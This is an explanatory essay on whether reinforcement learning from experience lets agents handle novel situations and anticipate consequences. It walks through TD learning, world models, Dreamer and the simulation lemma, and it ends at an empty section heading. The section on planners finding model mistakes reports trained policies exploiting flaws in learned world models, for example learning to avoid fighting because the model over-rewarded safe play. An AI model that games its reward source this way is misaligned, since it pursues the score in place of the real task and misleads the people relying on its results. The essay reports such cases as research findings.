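# Is learning from experience enough for AI to handle novel situations and foresee the consequences of its actions?

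## What does it mean to learn from experience, and who says it is enough?

In artificial intelligence, learning from experience means getting better at something by doing it and observing what follows. A system that learns this way generates its own training data, which records its actions and their results. Most language models, by contrast, start by learning to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of AI that studies systems that learn from experience. Its best-known product is probably AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

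Some of the field's leading figures now claim that learning from experience can work far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents which learn mostly from their own interactions with the world will surpass people in many domains, adapt to events they weren't trained for, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. David Silver led RL research at DeepMind for more than a decade. Richard Sutton co-wrote the field's textbook and has received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He also gave a public lecture on the essay, which his institute, Amii, published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Handling unfamiliar situations and foreseeing consequences are separate abilities, and an agent could easily have only one of them. For instance, it might predict the effects of its actions well in familiar settings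 but badly in new ones.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

A hotel guest steps into a shower she has never used. She feels the water (an observation), turns the handle (an action) and finds the result more or less pleasant (a reward). She repeats this for half a minute until the temperature is right. The next morning she gets it right in one turn.

Most researchers use RL's terms for the parts of this loop as the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines them. The guest is the agent, a system that observes an environment, acts on it and receives the results. Her experience is the record of her observations, actions and rewards. Her policy is the rule she uses to pick her next action, such as "if it's cold, a quarter turn to the left". In an artificial agent, the policy is usually a neural network.

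Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward. Value is the total future reward an agent expects from a state or an action, and it can differ sharply from the immediate reward. Suppose the guest turns the handle all the way to hot. She is comfortable for ten seconds, while the pipe still holds tepid water, and then the hot water scalds her. Turning the handle had a very low value even though its immediate reward was good. A world model is a learned predictor of what the environment will do next, given its present state and an action. In this case it would predict that hot water arrives ten seconds after the turn, so the guest could foresee the scald without suffering it.

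Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, write the loop as a pair of functions. At step $t$ the agent has a history $H_t = O_1, A_1, \dots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$ of observations and actions, and it chooses

$$A_t = \alpha(H_t).$$

The environment then returns the next observation,

$$O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is whatever randomness the world contributes. Reward is a special observation, a single number $R_t$ that arrives at every step and measures progress towards the goal. The agent's task is to make the accumulated reward as large as possible. A common way to add it up is the discounted sum

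$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Value is the expected size of this sum.

The agent can't observe the function $\varepsilon$ directly. It sees only the outputs, and a world model is its approximation of that function. The agent also has limited memory and computing power, and the environment keeps changing while it computes. Silver and colleagues give the example of a lion that attacks while its prey is still working out what to do. They count everything outside the decision-making part as environment, including the agent's own body, so a robot's broken wrist is a change in its environment.

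### What counts as a novel situation

An unfamiliar situation can differ from the agent's past in five main ways, and it matters a good deal which one the agent faces.

1. A new instance of a familiar task. The guest moves to another hotel, where the shower has the same sort of handle but a stiffer one.
2. A new combination of familiar parts. She has used separate hot and cold taps at a basin, and a hand-held shower head at home, but never the two together.
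3. A new goal. She has to rinse a dog, which needs lukewarm water. The plumbing behaves exactly as before, but her habit of turning the handle until the water is hot now gives the wrong result.
4. Changed rules of the environment. A plumber has swapped the pipes, and turning left now makes the water colder. Everything looks the same as yesterday, so she gets no warning.
5. A new interface or kind of object. Instead of a handle there is a touch panel with icons. The actions she learned no longer exist.

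Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. Real cases tend to mix different kinds of shift, which affect different parts of what the agent has learned. Knowledge of how plumbing works stays quite useful when the agent's goal changes, but a fixed habit doesn't. Both the knowledge and the habit go wrong when somebody swaps the pipes.

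Success in a new situation can also mean two things. Zero-shot generalisation is performing well at the first attempt, without further learning, and adaptation is performing well after some trials. The guest with the swapped pipes can't get it right the first time, because she has no way to know from her past or her surroundings that the pipes are swapped, but she adapts in twenty seconds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes research on first attempts, which aims to produce policies that work in unseen situations after deployment instead of fitting their training environments too closely.

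Which of the two matters depends on how much harm a first mistake does. A person can safely learn from a cold shower, but Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that meets a lion and has no chance to learn from it. They conclude that some knowledge has to be innate because it is needed before it can be learned. For an artificial agent, "innate" means whatever its designers supply before deployment. That could include experience gathered earlier, such as in a simulator, but this helps only if the earlier experience applies to the situations the agent later meets.

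### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

In 2021, Silver and colleagues proposed that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They were arguing against the custom of setting a separate objective for each ability, such as recognising objects, parsing sentences or dealing with other agents.

The argument is that natural environments are complicated, so an agent has to perceive, remember, plan and take others into account to collect much reward in one, even if the reward is very simple. Whatever behaviour collects the most reward must therefore include those abilities, even if no one specified them individually. For example, a squirrel that keeps its hunger down has to tell good nuts from bad, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about the location. On this view, the choice of reward hardly matters.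 An agent that earned one point for each round pebble would, if it were good enough at collecting them, study tides, make tools, persuade people to help and perhaps start a pebble-collecting company.

This claim describes a successful agent but leaves open how to build one. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent that learns by trial and error in a rich enough environment will in practice develop general intelligence. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, go blind, or face locusts or war. They argue that no single agent can hold the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so designers can't load it in advance, and the agent has to learn what its own life requires. They see generalisation as part of this learning. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and sooner or later a drought or an injury, and it does better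 if it can use its past experience.

"Reward is Enough" argues that a fixed collection of recorded data is unlikely to be enough, however large it is. Records of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, are unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent that can act can test its beliefs, and find and fill the most pressing gaps in its knowledge.

"Reward is Enough" qualifies its conjecture. It offers no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take, and it grants that one can construct environments in which the learning fails. It also says that an agent that keeps improving its reward must eventually acquire the abilities its environment *repeatedly* demands, which leaves out situations that come up only once.

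Most of their evidence is from games, and AlphaZero is the main example. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go programmers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned them all at once, found new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead. The same algorithm, applied to chess, learned a different set of skills. This is good evidence that one crude reward can produce many abilities. It is much weaker evidence about handling novel situations, because the algorithm learned each game from scratch and did not apply what it had learned in Go to chess. Even a position AlphaZero had never seen belonged to a familiar game with the same rules.

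### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay, written as a chapter for an MIT Press book, turns the hypothesis into something closer to a research programme. They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when RL systems mastered games, and an era of human data, when language models learned from text. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, strong systems are approaching the limit of what they can still learn from human data, which doesn't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of. They think experience has no such limit, because an agent generates better data as it improves.

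An era of experience would differ from the present in four respects. Agents would live in long streams instead of short episodes. A chatbot answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation, whereas a health assistant could follow one person's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice as it went. (Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, on the related idea that the world is too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so that learning has to go on for ever, as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports.)

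The agent would act in and observe its environment by operating computers, telescopes or laboratory equipment and reading sensors, not only by exchanging text with a user.

Rewards would also be grounded in the consequences of an agent's actions. At present an expert often judges a model's answer without anyone trying it out. In Silver and Sutton's example, a cook who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good is measuring a consequence. They argue that an agent trained on prejudgement can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They list dozens of signals that could serve as rewards instead, from exam results to energy consumption, and would let user feedback adjust which signals count.

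The remaining feature, planning from experience, involves foresight. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent learn a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including reward. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how the user's heart rate and sleep might change after each, and it would correct the model when its predictions were wrong. Sutton goes further in a set of lecture slides, where he equates knowing something with predicting experience.

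Their examples of situations nobody prepared for are a piece of hardware that breaks, a pandemic that changes how people live, and a discovery that sets off rapid technological change. In each case, a fixed system may become maladapted, while an agent that keeps learning could notice the change and work around it. It is reasonable to hope for this kind of adaptation when the agent gets several tries, but it doesn't help in a case like the gazelle's, where there is only one.

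The essay's new evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated roughly a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects each attempt. This supports the claim that experience can outgrow the human data it began with. But a proof checker offers close to ideal conditions for learning, because its verdicts are exact and immediate and a failed proof harms nobody.

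AI has gone much further since then in mathematics where software can check the proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's language model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a formal proof language, to 76,000. However, Claude learned from human text first, so a result like this can support adding experience to human data but hardly replacing human data with experience.

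Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the RL agents of the simulation era "did not leap the gap" to reality. Those agents solved closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and involve many rewards that seem ill-defined. Silver and Sutton expect agents to make the leap now because language-model agents can operate computers and RL has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. AlphaZero and AlphaProof do little to test this forecast, since both worked on closed problems. Experience in the physical world also takes time, and no agent can finish a drug trial overnight. Silver and Sutton list this as a safety benefit because it slows AI progress, but it also limits how much an agent can learn by trying, which counts against their optimism.

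### A company built on the claim

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company committed to reaching superintelligence by reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives its stated aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable source. The company plans to apply AlphaZero's method far more widely, with a "superlearner" that finds general knowledge without large human datasets, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026).

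The company had no established commercial product when it raised $1.1 billion in April, at a valuation of about $5 billion. Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its processors. On 7 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that six people had joined with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. The company confirmed the hires. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

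### Who doubts it

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat argues that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is too vague to mean much and that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. Silver and colleagues partly answer the charge of vagueness. They concede that a carefully chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that simple, ordinary rewards are enough to produce the abilities. Roitblat has a point about the lack of evidence beyond games and narrow tasks. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that a single number is an inadequate reward for an agent meant to respect several human concerns at once. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, in an essay summarised by the Russian report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), writes that present models have limits in continual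 learning and in building models of the world, and that researchers disagree on whether extending current designs will remove those limits or whether AI needs new designs. Others doubt the premise that human data is nearly used up. The Decoder cites a discussion between Adam Brown of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as a sign that some at DeepMind still expect language models to get much further, and adds that many at Anthropic and OpenAI agree.

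### Three readings of "enough"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "enough", which can stand for at least three claims. A person may accept one and reject the others.

One reading of the question is whether, in principle, an agent that learns by trial and error would come to handle novel situations and foresee what its actions cause if it had unlimited experience. This reading sets aside practical limits, including those of current methods. Silver and colleagues, for example, allow their ideal agent to use algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. The question still isn't trivial. Even endless practice in one hotel may not teach an agent how the taps work in the next, and an agent destroyed by its first mistake never gets unlimited experience.

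"Enough" can also mean enough *in practice*, with present methods and experience that is feasible to collect. Silver and Sutton claim something close to this when they say that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Testing that claim requires measuring how many trials an agent needed, how unfamiliar the test was, and how often the agent succeeded. The number of trials matters because a robot that has to fall ten million times before it can manage a staircase may be useless in a house, even if it can learn this way in a simulator.

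The last is *alone*, meaning without human data or built-in structure, which is anything the designers fix in advance. This idea draws on Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* sums up that lesson as the view that systems with massive computation and little built-in knowledge eventually outperform those in which people have encoded their own insight. Ineffable comes closest to relying on this idea. The 2025 essay does not go that far, because Silver and Sutton want to combine AlphaZero's ability to make discoveries with the breadth that human data gave language models. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and even AlphaZero, which studied no human games, had the rules of each game built in.

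Learning from experience "alone" is also harder to define than it seems. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. Similarly, an agent that asks a stranger for directions or looks something up in a manual is learning from experience, even though the information comes from people. So "without human data" can only sensibly mean that the agent wasn't trained on such data beforehand.

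## How does an agent come to anticipate the consequences of its actions?

An agent that learns from experience can keep track of consequences by storing the values of situations and actions, or by learning a world model and predicting what would happen. The hotel guest might remember only that turning the handle all the way to hot is a bad move, or she might foresee the scald. Researchers call agents that act on stored values model-free, and agents that choose by predicting outcomes model-based. The two can behave identically as long as nothing changes, so watching a trained agent at its usual task may not reveal which kind it is.

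### How values travel backwards

The usual way to learn values is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton introduced in the 1980s. Suppose an agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$. Its estimate for $s$ was $V(s)$. It can now make a slightly better one, because it has seen $r$ and can look up its estimate for $s'$. TD learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

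$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each update, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the term in brackets is the prediction error. Once the value estimates are right, the error averages zero and the estimates settle.

For example, a robot might cross a courtyard, a hall and a cellar, in that order, and collect a reward of 10 as it leaves the cellar. All values start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 1 for simplicity. On the first run, the robot's early moves change nothing because they bring no reward and lead to places worth 0. The last move produces an error of 10, which raises the cellar's value to 5. On the second run, the hall's value rises to 2.5 because it leads to the cellar, which is now worth 5. The courtyard's value doesn't rise until the third run.

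| After run | Courtyard | Hall | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |

Credit for the reward moves back one step per run. With this simple rule, a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 successful runs before the value of the opening position changes at all. Most modern agents therefore look further ahead than one step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common formula for the target, called the lambda-return:

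$$V_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the one-step target, setting it to 1 gives the sum of the rewards received, and values in between mix the two. At 0.95, the first run sends some credit to every earlier step, but a step 100 places before the reward gets only about 0.6% of it.

The same updates work for the value of an action in a state, usually written $Q(s,a)$, which an agent needs to choose between actions without a model. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, converges to the right values, but Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, point out that this guarantee requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often. They prove that other algorithms can do nearly as well as possible after a number of actions that grows only polynomially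 with the number of states and the length of the horizon. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe the state completely and that there are few enough states to list, neither of which is true on a city street, for instance.

### Late rewards are hard to trace

Discounting makes a reward $k$ steps away count for $\gamma^k$ of its size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its size. Kearns and Singh show that the effective horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, or about 100 steps at 0.99. An agent that takes ten actions a second therefore looks ahead about ten seconds, and a harm that arrives next week has practically no effect on its choices, even if it has experienced that harm many times. Raising $\gamma$ lengthens the horizon, but the discounted sum then includes more rewards unrelated to the present action, which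 makes the estimates noisier.

Even without discounting, a single reward at the end of a long task gives an agent little information about which step mattered. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent wins a game after making 100 moves, and only move 37 was decisive. A long lambda-return raises the value of all 100 positions, including the ones that followed pointless moves. To single out move 37, the agent has to compare this game with others in which it played that move differently. A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, and picking out one move from 100 takes nearly seven, so even an ideal learner with no luck in the game would need at least seven results. A real learner needs far more, because the other moves vary too and opponents differ. AlphaZero could learn from one result per game because it played millions of games against itself. A company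 that changes a hundred things about its product and then has a good year can't rerun that year millions of times to find out which changes helped.

### Predicting instead of remembering

An agent can use a world model to train its policy on simulated experience or to plan when choosing an action, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

Sutton's Dyna architecture (1990) lets an agent practice using its model. After each real step, the agent updates its values with the usual TD update and adds the observed transition to its model. Then it picks states it has visited before, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and applies the same update to the imagined transition as if it had happened. After one run, the robot in the courtyard would have all three moves in its model and could replay them to spread the credit back to the courtyard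 without a second trip. This replaces real experience with computation, which is useful when real experience is slow or dangerous.

MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, plans each time it chooses a move. AlphaZero searched through future positions using the actual rules of the game, whereas MuZero searches using a model it has learned. It encodes the current position as a list of numbers called a hidden state. From a hidden state and a candidate action, it predicts the next hidden state and the reward. For each hidden state, it also predicts a value and which actions are promising. The search repeatedly follows a promising sequence of actions to a state it hasn't explored, estimates that state's value, and uses the estimate to update the values of the earlier states in the sequence. MuZero then plays the move the search favoured most, and it trains its networks to imitate the search. The hidden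 state doesn't have to resemble a board, because it is trained only to support good predictions of reward, value and moves.

Planning like this takes a lot of computation. With four actions, there are about a million different sequences of ten steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* shows that when a planner samples possible futures, the computation it needs for each decision grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, and that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. MuZero reduces the computation by leaving most sequences unsearched and using its value estimate in place of everything beyond the end of the search.

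Agents built on language models can plan in a similar way. WebDreamer, a program for operating websites, has a language model predict what each of a few candidate actions would lead to, then scores the predicted outcomes. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tests a version that generates three continuations for each of three candidates and scores every continuation ten times before acting. The paper reports that a world model adds little when the agent also has a tutorial. That may be because a tutorial already states what the right actions lead to.

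### Training in imagination: the Dreamer line

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, are among the most successful descendants of Dyna. They learn a world model from real experience and then train their policy on sequences that the model generates.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. An encoder compresses each image into a compact code. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next code from past codes and actions. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the image to ensure the code keeps enough information. Training in imagination then starts from a remembered situation and runs forward for 16 steps without acting in the environment. A critic network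 uses lambda-returns to estimate the value of what comes after those steps, and an actor network learns to choose actions with high imagined returns. Dreamer therefore still stores values, but it learns most of them from predicted experience.

DreamerV3 used a single configuration and did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. It beat MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a designed curriculum. Collecting one requires obtaining a sequence of twelve items, including increasingly good tools, in a world that is different every time. Every Minecraft agent the team trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, which took nine days on one graphics processor. This is a strong result, but 100 million steps is nearly two months of continuous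 play, while experienced people need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The team also made blocks easier to break.

Hafner and colleagues switched off different training signals in DreamerV3 in turn and found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the agent observes. The reward and value signals mattered less for shaping its representations. This finding bears on the claim that reward is enough. Reward still determines what the agent does, but most of what it knows about the world seems to come from prediction, which lets it learn from every frame whether or not it receives a reward.

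Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went on to train a Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4, without any interaction with the real game. It learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first trains a model to predict the video, using a much larger network than DreamerV3's, then learns to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improves its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation it started from. To test the model, the team had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason.

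In 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It got a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, or about seven. An agent built by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 model on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Imagination helped most with the hardest items, so the agent learned something from imagined practice that it couldn't get by copying.

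The long-range foresight, however, came from people. Getting a diamond takes about 24,000 actions, but Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives it a horizon of only about 330 steps, or 17 seconds of play. The researchers therefore defined 20 separate tasks, each with its own reward, and led the agent through a fixed list of them. Dreamer 4 is also not evidence that experience alone is enough, because it learned from recordings of human play.

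Work in 2026 has mostly modified earlier Dreamer models. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts compact codes without reconstructing images. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) has the agent simulate several futures at once instead of one, and reports a 4.5% better score in a simple game of tag. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and two related models that replace its recurrent network with newer designs. All three are smaller advances than the one from DreamerV3 to Dreamer 4.

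### A room that loses its value

Suppose an agent has learned over many visits that action A leads through one door to a room worth 10, and action B leads through another to a room worth 5. One day it enters the first room through a side entrance and finds it empty, so that room is now worth 0. The agent then returns to the two doors to choose again.

If the agent relies on stored values, it takes A. It has lowered its value for the room, but under the TD rule the value of A changes only when the agent takes A. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trip lowers A from 10 to 5, level with B, and another lowers it to 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, A needs seven trips to fall below B. The agent has all the information it needs to choose correctly, but it can't combine that information in the form in which it is stored.

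An agent with a world model keeps the parts separate. Its model contains the facts that A leads to the first room, that B leads to the second, and that the rooms pay 0 and 5. It works out that A is worth 0 and takes B immediately. For longer chains, Kearns and Singh describe in another paper how to do the calculation, which is called value iteration. Start with every action worth 0, then repeatedly compute

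$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $P$ the probability of each next state, both taken from the model. The numbers converge, and the agent picks the action with the highest one.

An agent with a model can switch immediately only if it uses the model when it chooses, as MuZero does. A Dyna agent would keep choosing A until it had replayed the A transition often enough in simulation. DreamerV3 acts directly from its policy network without lookahead, so it would also keep choosing A until more simulated practice had changed the policy. The main advantage is that neither needs another real trip, but either would make the same mistake as a model-free agent if it had no time to practice before choosing. A neural network may also need many updates before one surprising observation changes its reward prediction.

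When the room is empty, the agent only wastes some trips. If the first room had caught fire instead, the model-free agent would have had to walk into the fire to learn not to choose A.

### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed a compromise in 1993. The successor representation stores, for each state or action, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. If $M(s,s')$ is that expected number of visits and $R(s')$ is the reward in state $s'$, then

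$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

In the example, the entry for A lists one visit to the first room and none to the second. When the first room's reward drops to 0, the sum for A immediately drops to 0 too, and the agent takes B without planning or extra trips. Looking up a sum takes far less computation than searching through a tree of possible futures.

The agent learns $M$ by the same TD rule as ordinary values, so $M$ becomes outdated in the same way. Suppose door A opens onto a corridor that leads to the first room. The agent later enters the corridor from the side and discovers that it now leads to the second room. A model-based agent combines these facts and predicts that A now leads to the second room. The successor representation still predicts the first room from A until the agent has gone through the door again, probably several times.

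It also builds in the agent's old habits. Suppose the first room holds a left and a right chest, and the agent has always opened the left one. If the left chest is now empty and the right one contains 8, the best plan is to take A and open the right chest. But $M$ records no visits to the right chest after A, so the sum for A is 0 and the agent chooses B for 5. The successor representation therefore adjusts at once when the values of places change, provided the agent's usual route is still the best one. It can't immediately adjust to a change in where actions lead, or value a route the agent never used to take.

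### Small errors add up

An agent can use a world model to revise all of these things, but the revisions are only as good as the model's predictions. A long forecast is a chain of short ones, each starting from the result of the last. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that a 100-step forecast is wholly correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 1,000 steps the chance is 0.00004, the same figure that discounting gave above.

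The simulation lemma, from the work of Kearns and Singh, limits how much this can distort a value estimate. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two environments, the real one and the model, with the same states, actions and discount factor and with rewards between 0 and 1. In every state and for every policy, the predicted probabilities of the next state may differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ (adding up the absolute differences), and the expected reward by at most $\epsilon_R$. Then for any one policy $\pi$, followed in both environments from any state $s$,

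$$|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat V$ is the value inside the model.

The squared term makes the bound very loose when the discount factor is close to 1. Suppose the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible value is 10 and the lemma bounds the error at 0.9. With a factor of 0.99, the largest possible value is 100 and the bound is 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

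Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic, because it counts errors as if the model could misplace another 1% for ever, even after it has misplaced everything. They track the overlap between the true and predicted futures instead. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which here is the $0.99^t$ of the simple calculation. Their corrected limit is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

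or about 50 out of 100 in the example. No better limit is possible, since they construct a case that reaches it. A real state pays 1 at every step for ever, and the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of dropping into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this to mean that progress must come from training models differently, because sharper analysis won't help.

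In most environments, errors are smaller than the worst case. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a related limit on error for environments in which nearby states have similar futures, and test it on 525 small artificial problems. The typical error was far below the limit, by a factor of about 29 in one set of problems and 286 in the other. But the limit holds only if discounting shrinks a small error faster than the environment and the agent's reactions can magnify it, so it doesn't cover a system that a slight push can topple.

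The lemma's hardest condition for an agent that learns from experience is accuracy in *every* state. The agent's model is accurate mainly in states the agent has visited, and whether it is accurate in others has to be tested separately.

### Planners find the model's mistakes

Searching for the best predicted outcome makes the problem worse. If 100 actions are all really worth 5, and a model's estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 7.5. A planner that picks that action still gets only 5. A stronger search considers more actions and finds larger errors. For this reason, Lobel and Parr note, the guarantee is weaker for a policy optimised inside a model, whose shortfall against the best real policy can be twice the error for a fixed policy.

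In practice, a learned model's errors aren't random, and a policy can learn to seek them out. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a game, and the controller learned to exploit the model's flaws. They made the simulated game noisier so that the flaws were harder to rely on.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to play a battle game between two teams of five heroes, with 206 units in all. Kieto trained the policy only inside a learned model of the game, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and then tested it in the real game against the game's built-in opponent. With imagined practice alone, the policy won no games. Adjusting the rewards and lengthening the episodes raised this to about a third of games on the "radiant" side, but further training repeatedly made the policy collapse within a few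 updates. The collapse did not show in the rewards inside the model. Real games showed that the policy was learning to stop fighting, because the model gave too much reward for safe play and the training penalised deaths.

The model had looked good on its original data, but for the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were, and after 200 steps its forecasts of the heroes' health were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Kieto's two main repairs were a continuous Dyna loop that retrained the model on the policy's latest real games and a penalty for moving too far from the version that had done best in reality. With both repairs, and with the death penalty removed, the policy won 70% of 600 real games on the radiant side. It won none on the other side, where the built-in opponent also never wins when it plays itself.

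This is one preprint about one game, and the built-in opponent won all its own radiant games in less than half the time. The loop also needed about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose between versions. Still, it is a useful warning that an agent training in imagination can't tell from inside its model that the model is wrong, so it has to keep checking against reality. Similarly, Hafner says on the podcast TalkRL that the earlier Dreamers kept collecting real data partly to fix flaws in the world model. Dreamer 4 can't do that while it trains, which may be why its policy has to stay close to human play. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a paper on robot learning, rehearses old skills inside a world model but describes that model as too inaccurate for optimising a policy.

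### The usual remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep imagined sequences short. An agent starts from a real, remembered situation, imagines a few steps and stops before the errors grow. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps, which is typical. If each step is 99% reliable, a 16-step forecast is wholly correct 85% of the time. For anything later, the agent relies on the critic's stored values, which can be out of date, as in the empty room example. Short sequences therefore replace some of the model's errors with errors in the values, and they work best when the distant future resembles the past.

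Replanning also limits the damage from forecasting errors. The agent plans many steps ahead but takes only the first, observes the result, and plans again from there, much as a driver keeps correcting the steering. Each observation resets the forecast, so errors don't accumulate across the steps already taken. However, the agent still relies on a long forecast to choose each step, and if an error in that forecast leads it to do something irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, replanning can't undo it.

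Many models also predict in latent space, forecasting a compressed code instead of every pixel. The model doesn't have to predict details such as leaves moving in the background, and each step takes less computation. Latent prediction can also tighten the limit that Timor and colleagues place on the total error, if small differences in the code stay small from one step to the next. They warn that a code with this property may also make each prediction less accurate, which can cancel the gain. Compression is also a risk for an agent that has to handle new situations, because training keeps the details that helped with past predictions and tasks, and a new task may depend on one that the code left out.

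## Why should past experience apply to a new situation?

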